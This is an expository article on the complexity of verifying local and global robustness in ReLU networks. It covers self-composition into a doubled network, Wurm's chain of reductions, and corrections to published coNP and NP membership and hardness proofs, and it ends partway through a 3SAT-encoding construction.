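# The computational complexity of global and local robustness of ReLU networks

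## What local and global robustness ask, and how hardness is measured

The robustness of a neural network is the degree to which its answers stay the same when its inputs change slightly. An image classifier that recognises a stop sign may give a different answer after a change to the pixels that a person would not notice. Testing can find such failures but cannot rule them out, because, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out, each test covers only one of the admissible inputs. Formal verification seeks a mathematical proof that holds for a whole set of inputs. Local robustness verification considers the inputs close to one chosen input, while global robustness verification seeks a guarantee for all inputs at once. Computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows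 with their size, gives a way to compare the difficulty of the two tasks.

### Networks, distances and the two definitions

A ReLU network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector x, computes Ax + b from a matrix of weights A and a vector of biases b, and then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every coordinate. Some layers, usually the last, leave out the ReLU. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, requires the weights to be rational numbers, so that a computer can store them exactly, and gives a small network with three ReLUs that computes the larger of two numbers:

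max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

A ReLU is active when its input is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. A network's activation pattern on an input is the set of ReLUs that are active. Among inputs that share a pattern, the network is a linear function plus a constant, which is easy to analyse. Analysing the whole network is harder because n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns.

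"Small change" needs a measure of distance. The L∞ distance between two inputs x and x′, written ‖x − x′‖∞, is the largest difference in any single coordinate. If two greyscale images are within L∞ distance ε of each other, no pixel differs by more than ε, although all of them may differ at once. The condition is equivalent to the linear inequalities −ε ≤ xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ ε for each coordinate i, so linear programming can handle it. Linear programming is the task of finding a point that satisfies a system of such inequalities, and fast methods exist for it.

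Now fix a network N, a domain D of admissible inputs, a perturbation size ε and a tolerance δ. The network is locally robust at a reference input x₀ if

∀x ∈ D: ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖N(x) − N(x₀)‖∞ ≤ δ.

The symbol ∀ means "for all". For classifiers, whose outputs are scores for the possible labels, a common variant drops δ and requires that the label with the highest score stay the same. Global robustness removes the fixed reference point:

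∀x ∈ D ∀x′ ∈ D: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖N(x) − N(x′)‖∞ ≤ δ.

This is the output-stability form of global robustness. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use it for one output at a time on a box-shaped domain. They say the essential difference from the local property is the number of variables, since both inputs vary in the global formula, while in the local formula x₀ is a constant and only x varies. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, states the global property with the same two quantifiers but lets D be all of n-dimensional space. Notation varies in the literature. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, write δ for the change in the input and ε for the change in the output.

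The global definition compares scores because requiring all nearby inputs to have equal labels would be nearly useless. A classifier that gives two different labels on a connected domain has a boundary between them, and inputs just either side of it receive different labels however small ε is, although their scores can be almost equal.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Let N(x) = ReLU(4x − 2) on the domain [0, 1], with ε = 0.1. The output is zero up to x = 0.5, then rises with slope 4 to 2 at x = 1.

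At x₀ = 0.2, the allowed perturbed inputs range from 0.1 to 0.3. Over that interval, 4x − 2 runs from −1.6 to −0.8, so the ReLU always outputs zero and the network is locally robust even with δ = 0. At x₀ = 0.55, the output is 0.2, and the perturbed inputs range from 0.45, where the output is 0, to 0.65, where it is 0.6. The output can therefore fall by 0.2 or rise by 0.4, so the network is locally robust there only if δ is at least 0.4.

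A network is globally robust when it is locally robust, with the same ε and δ, at every point of its domain. The smallest δ that works globally is therefore the largest one needed at any single point. In the example, the slope never exceeds 4, so two inputs at most 0.1 apart differ in output by at most 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The outputs at 0.55 and 0.65 differ by 0.4, so the network is globally robust exactly when δ ≥ 0.4.

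The domain here has infinitely many points, so no one can check them one at a time. Local checks at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would all return a perfect result without showing what happens at 0.55. A verdict at one point need not carry over to unchecked points, which Katz and colleagues list as a main drawback of local robustness. Most inputs to a deployed network will be unchecked points. Fukuda and colleagues give the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar readings of the surroundings should lead to similar control actions across a wide region of inputs. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which itself stays with local checks, network designers typically want to know about all the relevant neighbourhoods rather than a single one.

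### What counts as size, and what counts as easy

Complexity theory measures work against the size of a problem's input, which here includes the network. An instance of the global problem consists of N, D, ε and δ, written in binary; an instance of the local problem also includes x₀. Wurm defines the network's size as T · L, where T is the number of neurons and L is the number of bits in the longest weight or bias, and adds the bits of any linear constraints to get the size of the instance. The theory describes how the work grows as networks get larger, not how hard it is to check one particular network, for which the question has one fixed answer.

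A problem belongs to the class P if some algorithm solves every instance in time bounded by a polynomial in its size, such as n² or n³. Local robustness is in P for networks without ReLUs, where every neuron passes on its weighted sum unchanged. Wurm shows that the search for a violation then splits into a modest number of linear programs.

Networks with ReLUs require a different notion, the class NP. A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof, meaning one of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this network fail to be robust?" is in NP. For example, the inputs 0.55 and 0.65 prove that the example network is not globally robust for δ = 0.3, because its outputs on them are 0.2 and 0.6, which are too far apart. A problem belongs to coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof. "Is this network robust?" is in coNP, because a counterexample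 is a short proof of "no".

Inputs are real numbers, so a counterexample might in principle need a very long description. Wurm avoids this problem by using the activation pattern and the index of the failed output condition as the certificate. Linear programming can then determine whether some input produces that pattern and violates that condition.

A proof of "yes", however, has to cover infinitely many pairs. In the example, a one-line argument from the slope covers them all. No one knows how to give a short proof for every robust network, and doing so would imply that NP equals coNP, which few complexity theorists expect.

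Katz and colleagues call the verification problem NP-complete, whereas Wurm calls robustness coNP-complete. These results are consistent because Katz and colleagues negate the property and have their solver look for a counterexample, so "yes" means "not robust" in their problem and "robust" in Wurm's.

The P versus NP question is whether finding a solution can be much harder than checking one. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates it with Sudoku, where filling in the grid is laborious but checking a full one takes seconds. Most computer scientists expect that P and NP differ, but at the end of November 2026 no one had published a proof either way. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both just proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had long regarded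 as a warm-up. All the hardness results for robustness rest on the expectation that P ≠ NP.

### Reductions, completeness and the second level

Complexity theorists use reductions to compare problems. A polynomial-time reduction from problem A to problem B converts any instance of A, in polynomial time, into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B then yields a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A up to polynomial factors.

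Hardness proofs can link problems that look different. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. For each formula, the paper constructs a ReLU classifier that computes the same formula. A fast way to decide whether an attack on a ReLU classifier exists would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, and computer scientists have studied 3SAT for decades without finding a polynomial-time algorithm.

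A problem is coNP-complete if it belongs to coNP and every other problem in coNP reduces to it. Such problems are the hardest in the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would put all of coNP, and therefore all of NP, in P.

The polynomial hierarchy extends NP and coNP, and its levels are set by the number of switches between "there exists" (∃) and "for all" (∀). An NP problem has the form "there exists a short object such that …", and a coNP problem has the form "for all short objects, …". These two classes make up the first level, which has no switches. Problems at the second level have one switch, with the form ∃∀ for Σ₂P and ∀∃ for Π₂P.

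Σ₂P and Π₂P both contain problems related to robustness. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, considers backdoors, in which a patch pasted over part of any input forces the network to give a chosen label. A backdoor exists if there is one patch that works on all inputs (∃ followed by ∀), and deciding whether there is one is Σ₂P-complete when the patch takes its values from a finite list. Wurm proves that deciding whether every input has some small perturbation that changes its label is in Π₂P, but whether this problem is Π₂P-complete remains open.

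A problem's level in the polynomial hierarchy depends on the number of switches between ∀ and ∃, not on the number of variables. Wurm derives this for ReLU networks from a 1985 theorem of Sontag on statements about real numbers that use only addition and comparison. Under that theorem, a statement with k alternating blocks of quantifiers belongs at level k, where neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind form a single block. The global definition begins ∀x ∀x′, which is one block, so the problem stays in coNP even though two inputs vary instead of one.

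### Same class, different experience

Wurm proves that local and global robustness of ReLU networks are both coNP-complete, which seems hard to reconcile with what people who build verification tools report. Katz and colleagues found global robustness "significantly harder to prove" than local robustness. Nine years later, in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) classed global robustness as a 2-safety property, meaning a property of pairs of runs of a system, and called such properties "notoriously more expensive to verify". They report that local tools scaled to thousands of neurons when earlier global ones stopped at tens.

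The two findings are compatible because running time is measured for a particular program on a particular network, while a completeness result concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest instances of each size. A problem can be complete for its class and still have any number of easy instances, including the example network. The proof in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* uses networks constructed to encode a formula, regardless of how likely training is to produce them. It therefore shows that some ReLU networks are hard to check if P ≠ NP, but it doesn't establish whether the networks in use are among them.

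The hard cases are more than isolated exceptions, though. Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that, even when random noise perturbs every weight and bias of the network before the check, no verifier that always answers correctly runs in expected polynomial time, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently. Hardness also doesn't require many inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether the output stays at or above ½ on all of [0, 1] is coNP-complete even for networks with a single input and layers at most four neurons wide. The example network also has a single input in [0, 1], but it is easy because it has only one ReLU. In the narrow networks of that proof, the difficulty comes from adding layers.

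Complexity classes ignore polynomial factors in size, which can obscure the difference between local and global checks. A global check uses two copies of the network, so it handles 2n ReLUs instead of n. This only doubles the size, but an algorithm that tries every activation pattern would have to solve 2²ⁿ linear programs for a global check, compared with 2ⁿ for a local one. With 30 ReLUs and a million linear programs per second, the local check would take about 18 minutes and the global check more than 36,000 years. Real solvers skip most of the patterns, so these figures don't predict how long any actual tool would take. Both counts are exponential in n, and coNP-completeness is compatible with either.

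## Turning the global question into one query on a doubled network

A global check uses two copies of the network so that a tool can examine both inputs of a possible violation in one run. This technique, called self-composition, turns a property of pairs of runs into a property of single runs. It comes from software security research, where it appeared more than a decade before anyone applied it to neural networks.

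### Self-composition in program verification

Noninterference is a confidentiality requirement that a program's public outputs not depend on its secret inputs. To show a violation, one has to compare two runs with the same public inputs but different secret inputs, and find that their public outputs differ.

In the early 2000s, the common way to enforce noninterference was a type system that labels variables as public or secret and rejects programs in which secret data may reach a public variable. Such systems are imprecise and would typically reject a program that sets a public variable to h − h, where h is a secret number, even though the result is always zero. *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004) proposed a more exact method, which runs a program P followed by a copy P′ in which every variable has a new name. Because the copies share no variables,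 one run of the combined program contains two independent runs of the original. Noninterference now means that if the public variables of P and P′ start out equal, they also end up equal. This is a property of individual runs of the combined program, so existing logics and tools can handle it.

Barthe and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by Darvas, Hähnle and Sands that had already used the idea in a different logic. Terauchi and Aiken (2005), in *Secure Information Flow as a Safety Problem*, credit Barthe's group with the name "self-composition". They also found a problem with applying it in practice, and dealt with it by bringing back some of the older type-based analysis.

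Terauchi and Aiken used the method for 2-safety properties, which two finite runs can refute. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, made this part of a general theory. They model a system as the set of its possible runs. An ordinary property specifies which runs are acceptable, while a hyperproperty specifies which sets of runs are acceptable and can therefore relate runs to one another. A hyperproperty is k-safety if every violation shows up in at most k finite runs. Their example is a system that splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them, even across separate runs. They prove that a system has a given k-safety property exactly when k copies of it, running in parallel, have a corresponding ordinary safety property.

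Global robustness is a 2-safety property because refuting it takes a pair of inputs, such as 0.55 and 0.65 in the example network. A single run can refute local robustness because the reference input and its output are known in advance. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, explain that global specifications need hyperproperties because they lack this reference point.

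### From programs to networks

Feedforward networks are easier to compose than programs because they always stop and their input determines every intermediate value, whereas a program may run forever or make random choices. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) explain in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* that "for all runs" therefore means "for all inputs" for a network. They define the self-composition of a network f as the function that takes a pair (x, x′) to (f(x), f(x′)).

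Katz and colleagues had used two side-by-side copies of the network in 2017. Their solver, Reluplex, searches for values that satisfy a system of linear constraints and ReLU equations. They gave it copies N₁ and N₂ with separate inputs x₁ and x₂, linear constraints that keep the inputs close, and the condition that the two copies' scores for some label differ by at least the tolerance. Any solution is a counterexample to global robustness.

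Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, merge the copies into one network, which they call a product network. A layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b becomes a layer with

weights [W 0; 0 W] and biases [b; b],

where the semicolons separate rows of blocks. The zero blocks keep the copies independent until a final layer compares their outputs. The property they check is fairness, in the sense that two similar individuals must receive the same classification. Since the product is itself a neural network, they can pass it to an existing verifier. The similarity condition stays outside the network, as a set of linear constraints that tie the coordinates of x′ to those of x.

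Some verifiers accept only a box of inputs, meaning a separate range for each coordinate, and the set of all close pairs is not a box. Boetius and Leue solve this with two small auxiliary networks, built by hand rather than trained. The first maps points of a box to the pairs of inputs to compare. The second maps the resulting outputs to a number that is non-negative exactly when they satisfy the property. For global robustness, the box contains an input x and a perturbation τ with coordinates between −ε and ε. The first network returns x and x′, where x′ is x + τ, moved back into the domain if it falls outside. The second computes δ − ‖N(x) − N(x′)‖∞. Boetius and Leue prove that the original network has the hyperproperty exactly when this number is non-negative on the whole box. They left experiments to future work.

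### Building the query

Two changes turn this into an ordinary local robustness query. Rescaling τ makes the box a cube, which is a ball in the L∞ distance. Replacing the single output number with a list of scores, following a construction by Wurm, makes the network a classifier.

Let N have n inputs, m outputs and domain [0, 1]ⁿ. Rescaling each coordinate and its ε turns any other bounded box into this one.

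1. Its input is a pair (x, u), where x and u each have n coordinates between 0 and 1. The vector x is an input to N, and u encodes the perturbation.
2. It computes t = x + ε(2u − 1), where subtracting 1 applies to every coordinate. As uᵢ goes from 0 to 1, the perturbation of coordinate i goes from −ε to ε.
3. It clips every coordinate to the domain: x′ᵢ = ReLU(tᵢ) − ReLU(tᵢ − 1). This is 0 for negative tᵢ, tᵢ itself between 0 and 1, and 1 for anything larger.
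4. It runs one copy of N on x and another on x′.
5. For each output j of N it returns N(x)ⱼ − N(x′)ⱼ − δ and N(x′)ⱼ − N(x)ⱼ − δ. It also returns one further output that is always 0.

The pairs (x, x′) that arise in this way are exactly the pairs of domain points within ε of each other. The point x′ is always within ε of x because t differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate, and clipping cannot move t farther from x, which is already in the domain. Conversely, for any domain points x and x′ within ε of each other, setting uᵢ = ½ + (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)/(2ε) gives values between 0 and 1 that produce x′.

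At a given (x, u), the first 2m outputs are all at most 0 exactly when no output of N differs by more than δ between x and x′. N is therefore globally robust exactly when the zero output is maximal at every point of the cube [0, 1]²ⁿ. This cube is the L∞ ball of radius ½ around its centre (½, …, ½). At the centre, x′ = x because u = ½, so both copies of N agree and the first 2m outputs all equal −δ. If δ is positive, the classifier labels the centre "zero", and the global question about N becomes the local question of whether the doubled network keeps that label throughout the ball.

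When two outputs of N differ by exactly δ, one of the first 2m outputs equals 0 and ties with the zero output. The query matches the definition of global robustness only if the tie-breaking rule favors the zero output. If the rule favors the other output, the query decides the stricter property that all differences stay below δ, which is the version Katz and colleagues use.

The clipping in step 3 prevents false alarms. The network ReLU(4x − 2) + 100·ReLU(x − 1) agrees with the example network on [0, 1] but rises steeply above 1. Without clipping and with ε = 0.1, the query would compare x = 1 with 1.1 and report a difference of 10.4, although 1.1 is not an admissible input.

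### What the construction costs

If N has r ReLUs, the two copies have 2r. Clipping adds 2n, and passing x forward while the network computes x′ adds at most n, since ReLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ for non-negative inputs. The doubled network therefore has 2n inputs, 2m + 1 outputs, at most 2r + 3n ReLUs and one additional ReLU layer. Constructing it takes time proportional to the size of N.

The overhead depends on the shape of the network. Each of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz's group studied has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs, so its doubled version has 10 inputs, 11 outputs and at most 615 ReLUs. For an image classifier with 784 pixels and 1,000 ReLUs, the doubled version has at most 4,352 ReLUs, more than half of which clip pixels or pass them forward. Most of the additional ReLUs are easy for a solver, because those that pass x forward never change a value and clipping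 matters only for pixels within ε of 0 or 1.

A counterexample to the local query is also easy to translate back to the original network N. Steps 2 and 3 convert the point (x, u) that the solver returns into two inputs, which anyone can check by running N on each.

### The example network, doubled

For N(x) = ReLU(4x − 2) and ε = 0.1, the doubled network has inputs x and u, and x′ is x + 0.2u − 0.1 after clipping. A local check on N has at most two activation patterns to consider. The two copies of the ReLU have four:

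| ReLU in the copy that receives x | ReLU in the copy that receives x′ | Largest difference in output | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | zero | 0 | every such pair |
| active | zero | 0.4 | x = 0.6, x′ = 0.5 (u = 0) |
| zero | active | 0.4 | x = 0.5, x′ = 0.6 (u = 1) |
| active | active | 0.4 | for example x = 0.7, x′ = 0.8 (u = 1) |

Each row is a small linear program. When only the copy that receives x is active, the difference is 4x − 2 and the constraints are x′ ≤ 0.5 and x ≤ x′ + 0.1, so the maximum is at x = 0.6. The two ReLUs that clip t bring the number of activation patterns to sixteen, but only six can occur, because t is clipped at 0 only where both copies output zero and at 1 only where both are active.

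The largest entry is 0.4, which matches the threshold found earlier from the slope. With δ = 0.3, the point (x, u) = (0.6, 0) gives outputs 0.1, −0.7 and 0, so the zero output is not maximal and the network is not globally robust. With δ = 0.4, no output exceeds 0.

### Wurm's chain of reductions

Wurm connects the global and local questions through a longer chain, in which each arrow means "reduces to":

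global stability → network equivalence → local classification robustness → local stability → interval verification.

Stability limits the change in the outputs to δ, and classification robustness requires the label to stay the same. Network equivalence is the question of whether two networks compute the same function. Interval verification is the question of whether every input that satisfies given linear constraints produces an output that satisfies other given linear constraints.

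Wurm reduces global stability to equivalence by building a network with inputs x and y. The network uses y to generate a perturbed input x′, runs N on x and x′, and returns ReLU(N(x′)ⱼ − N(x)ⱼ − δ) and ReLU(N(x)ⱼ − N(x′)ⱼ − δ) for each j. These outputs are zero everywhere exactly when N is globally stable, so the last step is to check whether the new network is equivalent to one whose weights and biases are all zero.

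For the next reduction, Wurm takes two networks, subtracts each one's outputs from the other's, and adds an output that is always zero. The networks are equivalent exactly when the zero output is maximal at every input. This condition is local classification robustness at the origin with an infinite radius, since Wurm's domain is all of n-dimensional space.

The reduction from labels to stability uses β, the sum of the amounts by which other scores exceed the required label's score. This sum is zero throughout the ball exactly when the label is right throughout the ball. But β would also be stable with tolerance 0 if it were a positive constant. Wurm therefore adds a second output, ReLU(β − d), where d is the sum of the coordinate distances from the reference point. If β is a positive constant, this output changes as the input moves away from the reference point, so the stability check fails.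 The doubled network doesn't need this second output, because its ball is centred on the cube's centre, where β is always zero.

Local stability then reduces to interval verification, again with two copies of the network. Linear constraints fix one copy's input at the reference point and keep the other copy's input within ε of it. Further constraints keep the two outputs within δ of each other.

The global question could be posed directly as interval verification, because |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε is a pair of linear constraints on the doubled network's inputs. The longer route is useful because it shows that much less flexible questions are enough to express the global question. It also transfers hardness from one problem to the next, which Wurm uses to prove coNP-completeness.

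One constant in the first reduction is wrong. Wurm generates the perturbation of each coordinate with

f(y) = ε · (ReLU(y) − ReLU(y − 1) − ½)

and gives its range as [−ε, ε]. The difference of the two ReLUs lies between 0 and 1, so the bracket lies between −½ and ½, and the actual range is [−ε/2, ε/2]. As printed, the reduction tests only perturbations half as large as it should. For the example network with ε = 0.1, it would compare inputs at most 0.05 apart, find a largest difference of 0.2 and accept δ = 0.3, although the correct threshold is 0.4. Replacing ε with 2ε in the formula repairs the reduction, and Wurm's theorem stands. There is also a smaller mismatch. Wurm's definition of global stability requires differences strictly below δ, while the reduction allows δ itself, so the two can disagree only when the largest difference is exactly δ.

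### Which properties the method covers

Self-composition works for properties that must hold for all pairs of inputs, or for all groups of k inputs when k is fixed. Boetius and Leue apply it to Lipschitz continuity, which limits the change in the output to a constant K times the change in the input. The checking network for this property must receive the inputs as well as the outputs. For a fairness property with a sensitive attribute that takes A values, they use A copies of the network, one for each value, and give every copy the same remaining attributes.

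They also treat monotonicity, the requirement that an output never rise when a particular input coordinate rises. Their formula is too strict because it lets the other coordinates differ between the two copies. Two inputs that agree in the chosen coordinate would then have to produce equal outputs, so the output could depend only on that coordinate. The usual property keeps the other coordinates equal, and a doubled network can enforce this by feeding them to both copies.

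Some hyperproperties are not k-safety properties for any k. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a limit on a system's mean response time over all its runs, which no fixed number of runs can refute. Similarly, no fixed number of inputs can refute a lower bound on a network's average score over its domain. Properties of the form "for every input there exists another input such that …" are also not k-safety properties, and *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) develops a different technique for them.

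### What the word "local" hides

The query on the doubled network has the form of a local robustness query, but its ball contains every admissible input and every admissible perturbation. Solvers for local robustness usually benefit from a small ball. Katz and colleagues explain that Reluplex saves most of its work by showing that particular ReLUs stay active or stay at zero for every input in the ball. For example, around x₀ = 0.2 a solver can replace the ReLU of the example network with the constant 0. In the global query, x ranges over all of [0, 1], so the solver can't fix either copy of that ReLU.

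The two copies in the doubled network are also related in a way that a general-purpose solver may miss. A simple way to bound a network's output is to compute a range for each neuron separately. On the full cube, this gives a range of [0, 2] for both N(x) and N(x′), so their difference appears to reach 2, five times its true maximum. The calculation ignores the fact that x and x′ are never more than 0.1 apart. Program verifiers face the same difficulty with self-composed programs, where proofs tend to become manageable only after a tool lines up the copies and tracks how their states are related. Boetius and Leue therefore expect that specialised encodings of the two copies will remain necessary.

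Splitting the domain into smaller pieces tightens the ranges. If x is between 0.7 and 0.8, then x′ is between 0.6 and 0.9, and the same calculation limits the difference to 0.8. But the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. Splitting each coordinate into ten intervals gives 100,000 pieces for a network with five inputs.

Katz and colleagues suggest dividing a global check in this way and testing the parts on separate machines. If both inputs must come from the same part, however, the check misses pairs that straddle a border. Suppose a network's output rises linearly from 0 at x = 0.45 to 1 at x = 0.55 and is constant elsewhere. With ε = 0.1 and a border at 0.5, neither half contains a pair whose outputs differ by more than 0.5, yet the outputs at 0.45 and 0.55 differ by 1. Splitting the doubled network's cube avoids this problem, because each piece restricts x and u,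 but x′ can still lie across the border.

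## Proof that the local and the global question are both coNP-complete

To prove that a problem is coNP-complete, one must show that it is in coNP and that it is coNP-hard. Wurm proves hardness for global robustness, the first problem in the chain of reductions, and membership for interval verification, the last. Both results therefore hold for every problem in the chain, including local robustness. The same arguments also work directly on the two robustness questions, which makes it easier to see where the questions differ.

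### The certificate for a violation

Suppose a network N with k ReLUs is not globally robust. Then its domain contains two inputs x and x′, at most ε apart, such that N(x)ⱼ − N(x′)ⱼ > δ for some output j. (If the difference is negative, we swap x and x′.) The certificate consists of the index j and the activation patterns of x and x′. Each pattern takes one bit per ReLU, so the two patterns take 2k bits.

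In the local question, x′ is the known reference input x₀, so N(x₀) can be computed directly. The certificate needs only the k bits for the pattern of x, along with j and the sign of the difference. For one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs, the patterns take 300 bits in the local case and 600 bits in the global case.

To check a certificate, the computer sets up a linear program. Its variables are the coordinates of the inputs and the values of all the neurons. A ReLU with input z and output y contributes one of two sets of conditions:

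- y = z and z ≥ 0, if the certificate marks the ReLU as active;
- y = 0 and z ≤ 0, if the certificate marks it as zero.

At z = 0 both sets allow the same output, so it doesn't matter which one the certificate contains. Further inequalities keep x and x′ in the domain and within ε of each other, and the last one, N(x)ⱼ − N(x′)ⱼ > δ, expresses the violation of the output condition. The program uses the network's weights as coefficients, so its size is proportional to that of the network.

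Any solution of this program is a violating pair, and conversely, every violating pair solves the program for its own activation patterns. A false certificate leads to a program without a solution, so the checker rejects it.

The violated output condition is a strict inequality, but ordinary linear programs allow only ≤ and ≥. Wurm cites a known result that systems with some strict inequalities can still be solved in polynomial time. On a closed and bounded domain, it is simpler to maximise N(x)ⱼ − N(x′)ⱼ under the other constraints and compare the maximum with δ.

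For the example network with δ = 0.3, the certificate "active for x, zero for x′" is valid, because the pair 0.6 and 0.5 solves its program. The certificate "zero for both" would require 0 > 0.3, so the checker rejects it.

Verification papers have repeatedly given versions of this argument. Wurm points out in a later paper that they are all the one-block case of Sontag's 1985 theorem.

### The gap in the first membership proof

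A more obvious certificate would be the violating input itself. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses an input as the certificate in its proof that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem there is to decide whether some input satisfies given linear constraints while the network's output satisfies others. The checker runs the certificate through the network and tests the constraints.

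Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found a gap in this argument. The check takes polynomial time in the length of the input, but nothing in the proof limits that length. Most real numbers have no finite description, and even a fraction could need exponentially many digits. Sälzer and Lange add that, without some bound, a procedure that guesses inputs isn't even guaranteed to find every solution eventually.

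The worry is justified for other kinds of neurons. If a neuron computes z², its output equals 2 only at z = √2 and z = −√2, which are both irrational. A chain of twenty such neurons starting from the constant 2 produces a number with more than a million binary digits, and an output condition can require one of the inputs to equal that number.

ReLU networks avoid this problem because they are linear once the activation pattern is fixed. Sälzer and Lange fix it by guessing which linear piece each neuron uses and then solving the remaining linear program. They do this for all piecewise linear activation functions. Some of these functions jump at the border between two pieces, which makes some of the border conditions strict. Sälzer and Lange add an auxiliary variable to each strict condition and look for a solution in which all these variables are negative. Using one variable for all the strict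 conditions would also work and would keep this step an ordinary linear program.

The missing bound follows from the repair. If a linear program on a bounded domain has a solution, it has one at a corner of the region defined by its constraints. A corner is the solution of a system of equations taken from the constraints, so Cramer's rule gives each of its coordinates as a ratio of two determinants. With s variables and integer coefficients of b bits, a determinant has at most about s·(b + log s) bits, which is polynomial in the size of the network. So if a suitable input exists, there is also one of polynomial length. Katz and colleagues had chosen a valid certificate and omitted only the proof that it was short enough.

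Katz and colleagues also had the main idea of the proof. To show that their solver can settle every instance, they let it split on every ReLU, with one case for active and one for zero. They observe that a linear program remains at the end of each branch, and each such branch corresponds to one activation pattern.

The gap reappeared in later work. According to Sälzer and Lange, an extended version of the *Reluplex* paper left it open. *OccRob* (2023) studies whether a rectangle placed over part of an image can change the label. Its proof of NP membership also guesses the position and colouring of the rectangle without limiting the length of the numbers. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) reports the same problem in a published proof about the approximate equivalence of two networks. The theorems are not in doubt, because such proofs can use the activation pattern instead of the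 input.

Membership can also be proved with mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU becomes a few linear inequalities with an additional variable that is 0 or 1, and together these variables encode the activation pattern. Sälzer and Lange note that the inequalities need a bound on the size of each neuron's input. Such bounds exist if the domain is a box, but generally not if the domain is all of n-dimensional space, as in Wurm's definition of global robustness.

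The difficulty of verification depends on the length of the ReLU pattern in the certificate. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, a computer can try all the patterns, and Sälzer and Lange conclude that verification then takes polynomial time however many inputs and linear neurons the network has. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) consider a network that receives its own output as its next input, like a controller that acts at every time step. After T steps, the pattern has T times as many bits. If T is written in binary, the pattern can be exponentially longer than the instance. They prove that deciding whether some starting point reaches a given region within T steps is then complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide it.

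### Encoding a formula, and a second error

To prove coNP-hardness, it is enough to reduce from one problem already known to be coNP-complete, usually deciding whether a 3SAT formula is unsatisfiable. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses that must all be true, and each clause joins three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. The reduction must turn any formula into a network that is robust exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

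Katz and colleagues had already turned formulas into networks for their verification problem. They represent true by 1 and false by 0, and the negation of x by 1 − x. For a clause with literal values q₁, q₂ and q₃, their network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. The final output is the sum of the clause values, and it equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them.

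This works as long as every input is 0 or 1, but a network accepts all the numbers in between. If every input is ½, every literal has the value ½, so the literals of each clause add up to 1½ and the clause counts as true. To exclude such inputs, Katz and colleagues add a test for each input x. It computes

ReLU(η − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + η)

for a small constant η, and they require the result to lie between 0 and η. They state that only inputs within η of 0 or 1 pass. Sälzer and Lange show that every x in [0, 1] passes when η is at most ½. In particular, the test returns 0 at x = ½. The input with ½ in every position therefore meets all the constraints, and the reduction as printed would classify every formula as satisfiable.

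Sälzer and Lange mention that the extended version of the *Reluplex* paper corrects this error, and they give a different correction. Their test computes

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also describe an error of the same type in a proof by Ruan and colleagues, which treats every negative number as false. The numbers −3 and −1 then mean the same thing, but adding 2 makes one of them positive and leaves the other negative.

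With their corrected test, Sälzer and Lange prove that verification stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. It also stays NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases all come from a set consisting of 0, any one positive fraction and any one negative fraction. Restricting the weights that a trained network may use is therefore unlikely to make verification easy.

These results concern verification with freely chosen output constraints. The correction depends on that freedom because it requires the test for each variable to output exactly zero. Such a requirement cannot be part of a robustness question, which concerns only whether outputs differ by more than δ. The network itself must therefore ensure that inputs between 0 and 1 do not help an attacker.

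### Wurm's network, layer by layer

Wurm achieves this by giving intermediate inputs low scores. The construction relies on the clamp

Ψ(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1),

the same function that clips perturbed inputs to the range from 0 to 1 in the doubled network. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network N has n inputs and one output.

1. The first two layers replace the input a for each variable with s = Ψ(a), which lies between 0 and 1.
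2. The third layer passes s on and computes 1 − s for the negation.
3. The fourth layer computes the literal values. The variable gets 2·ReLU(s − ½), and its negation gets 2·ReLU(½ − s).
4. The fifth and sixth layers add the three literal values of each clause and apply Ψ to the sum. The result is the clause value.
5. The seventh layer adds up the clause values, and the total is N(x).

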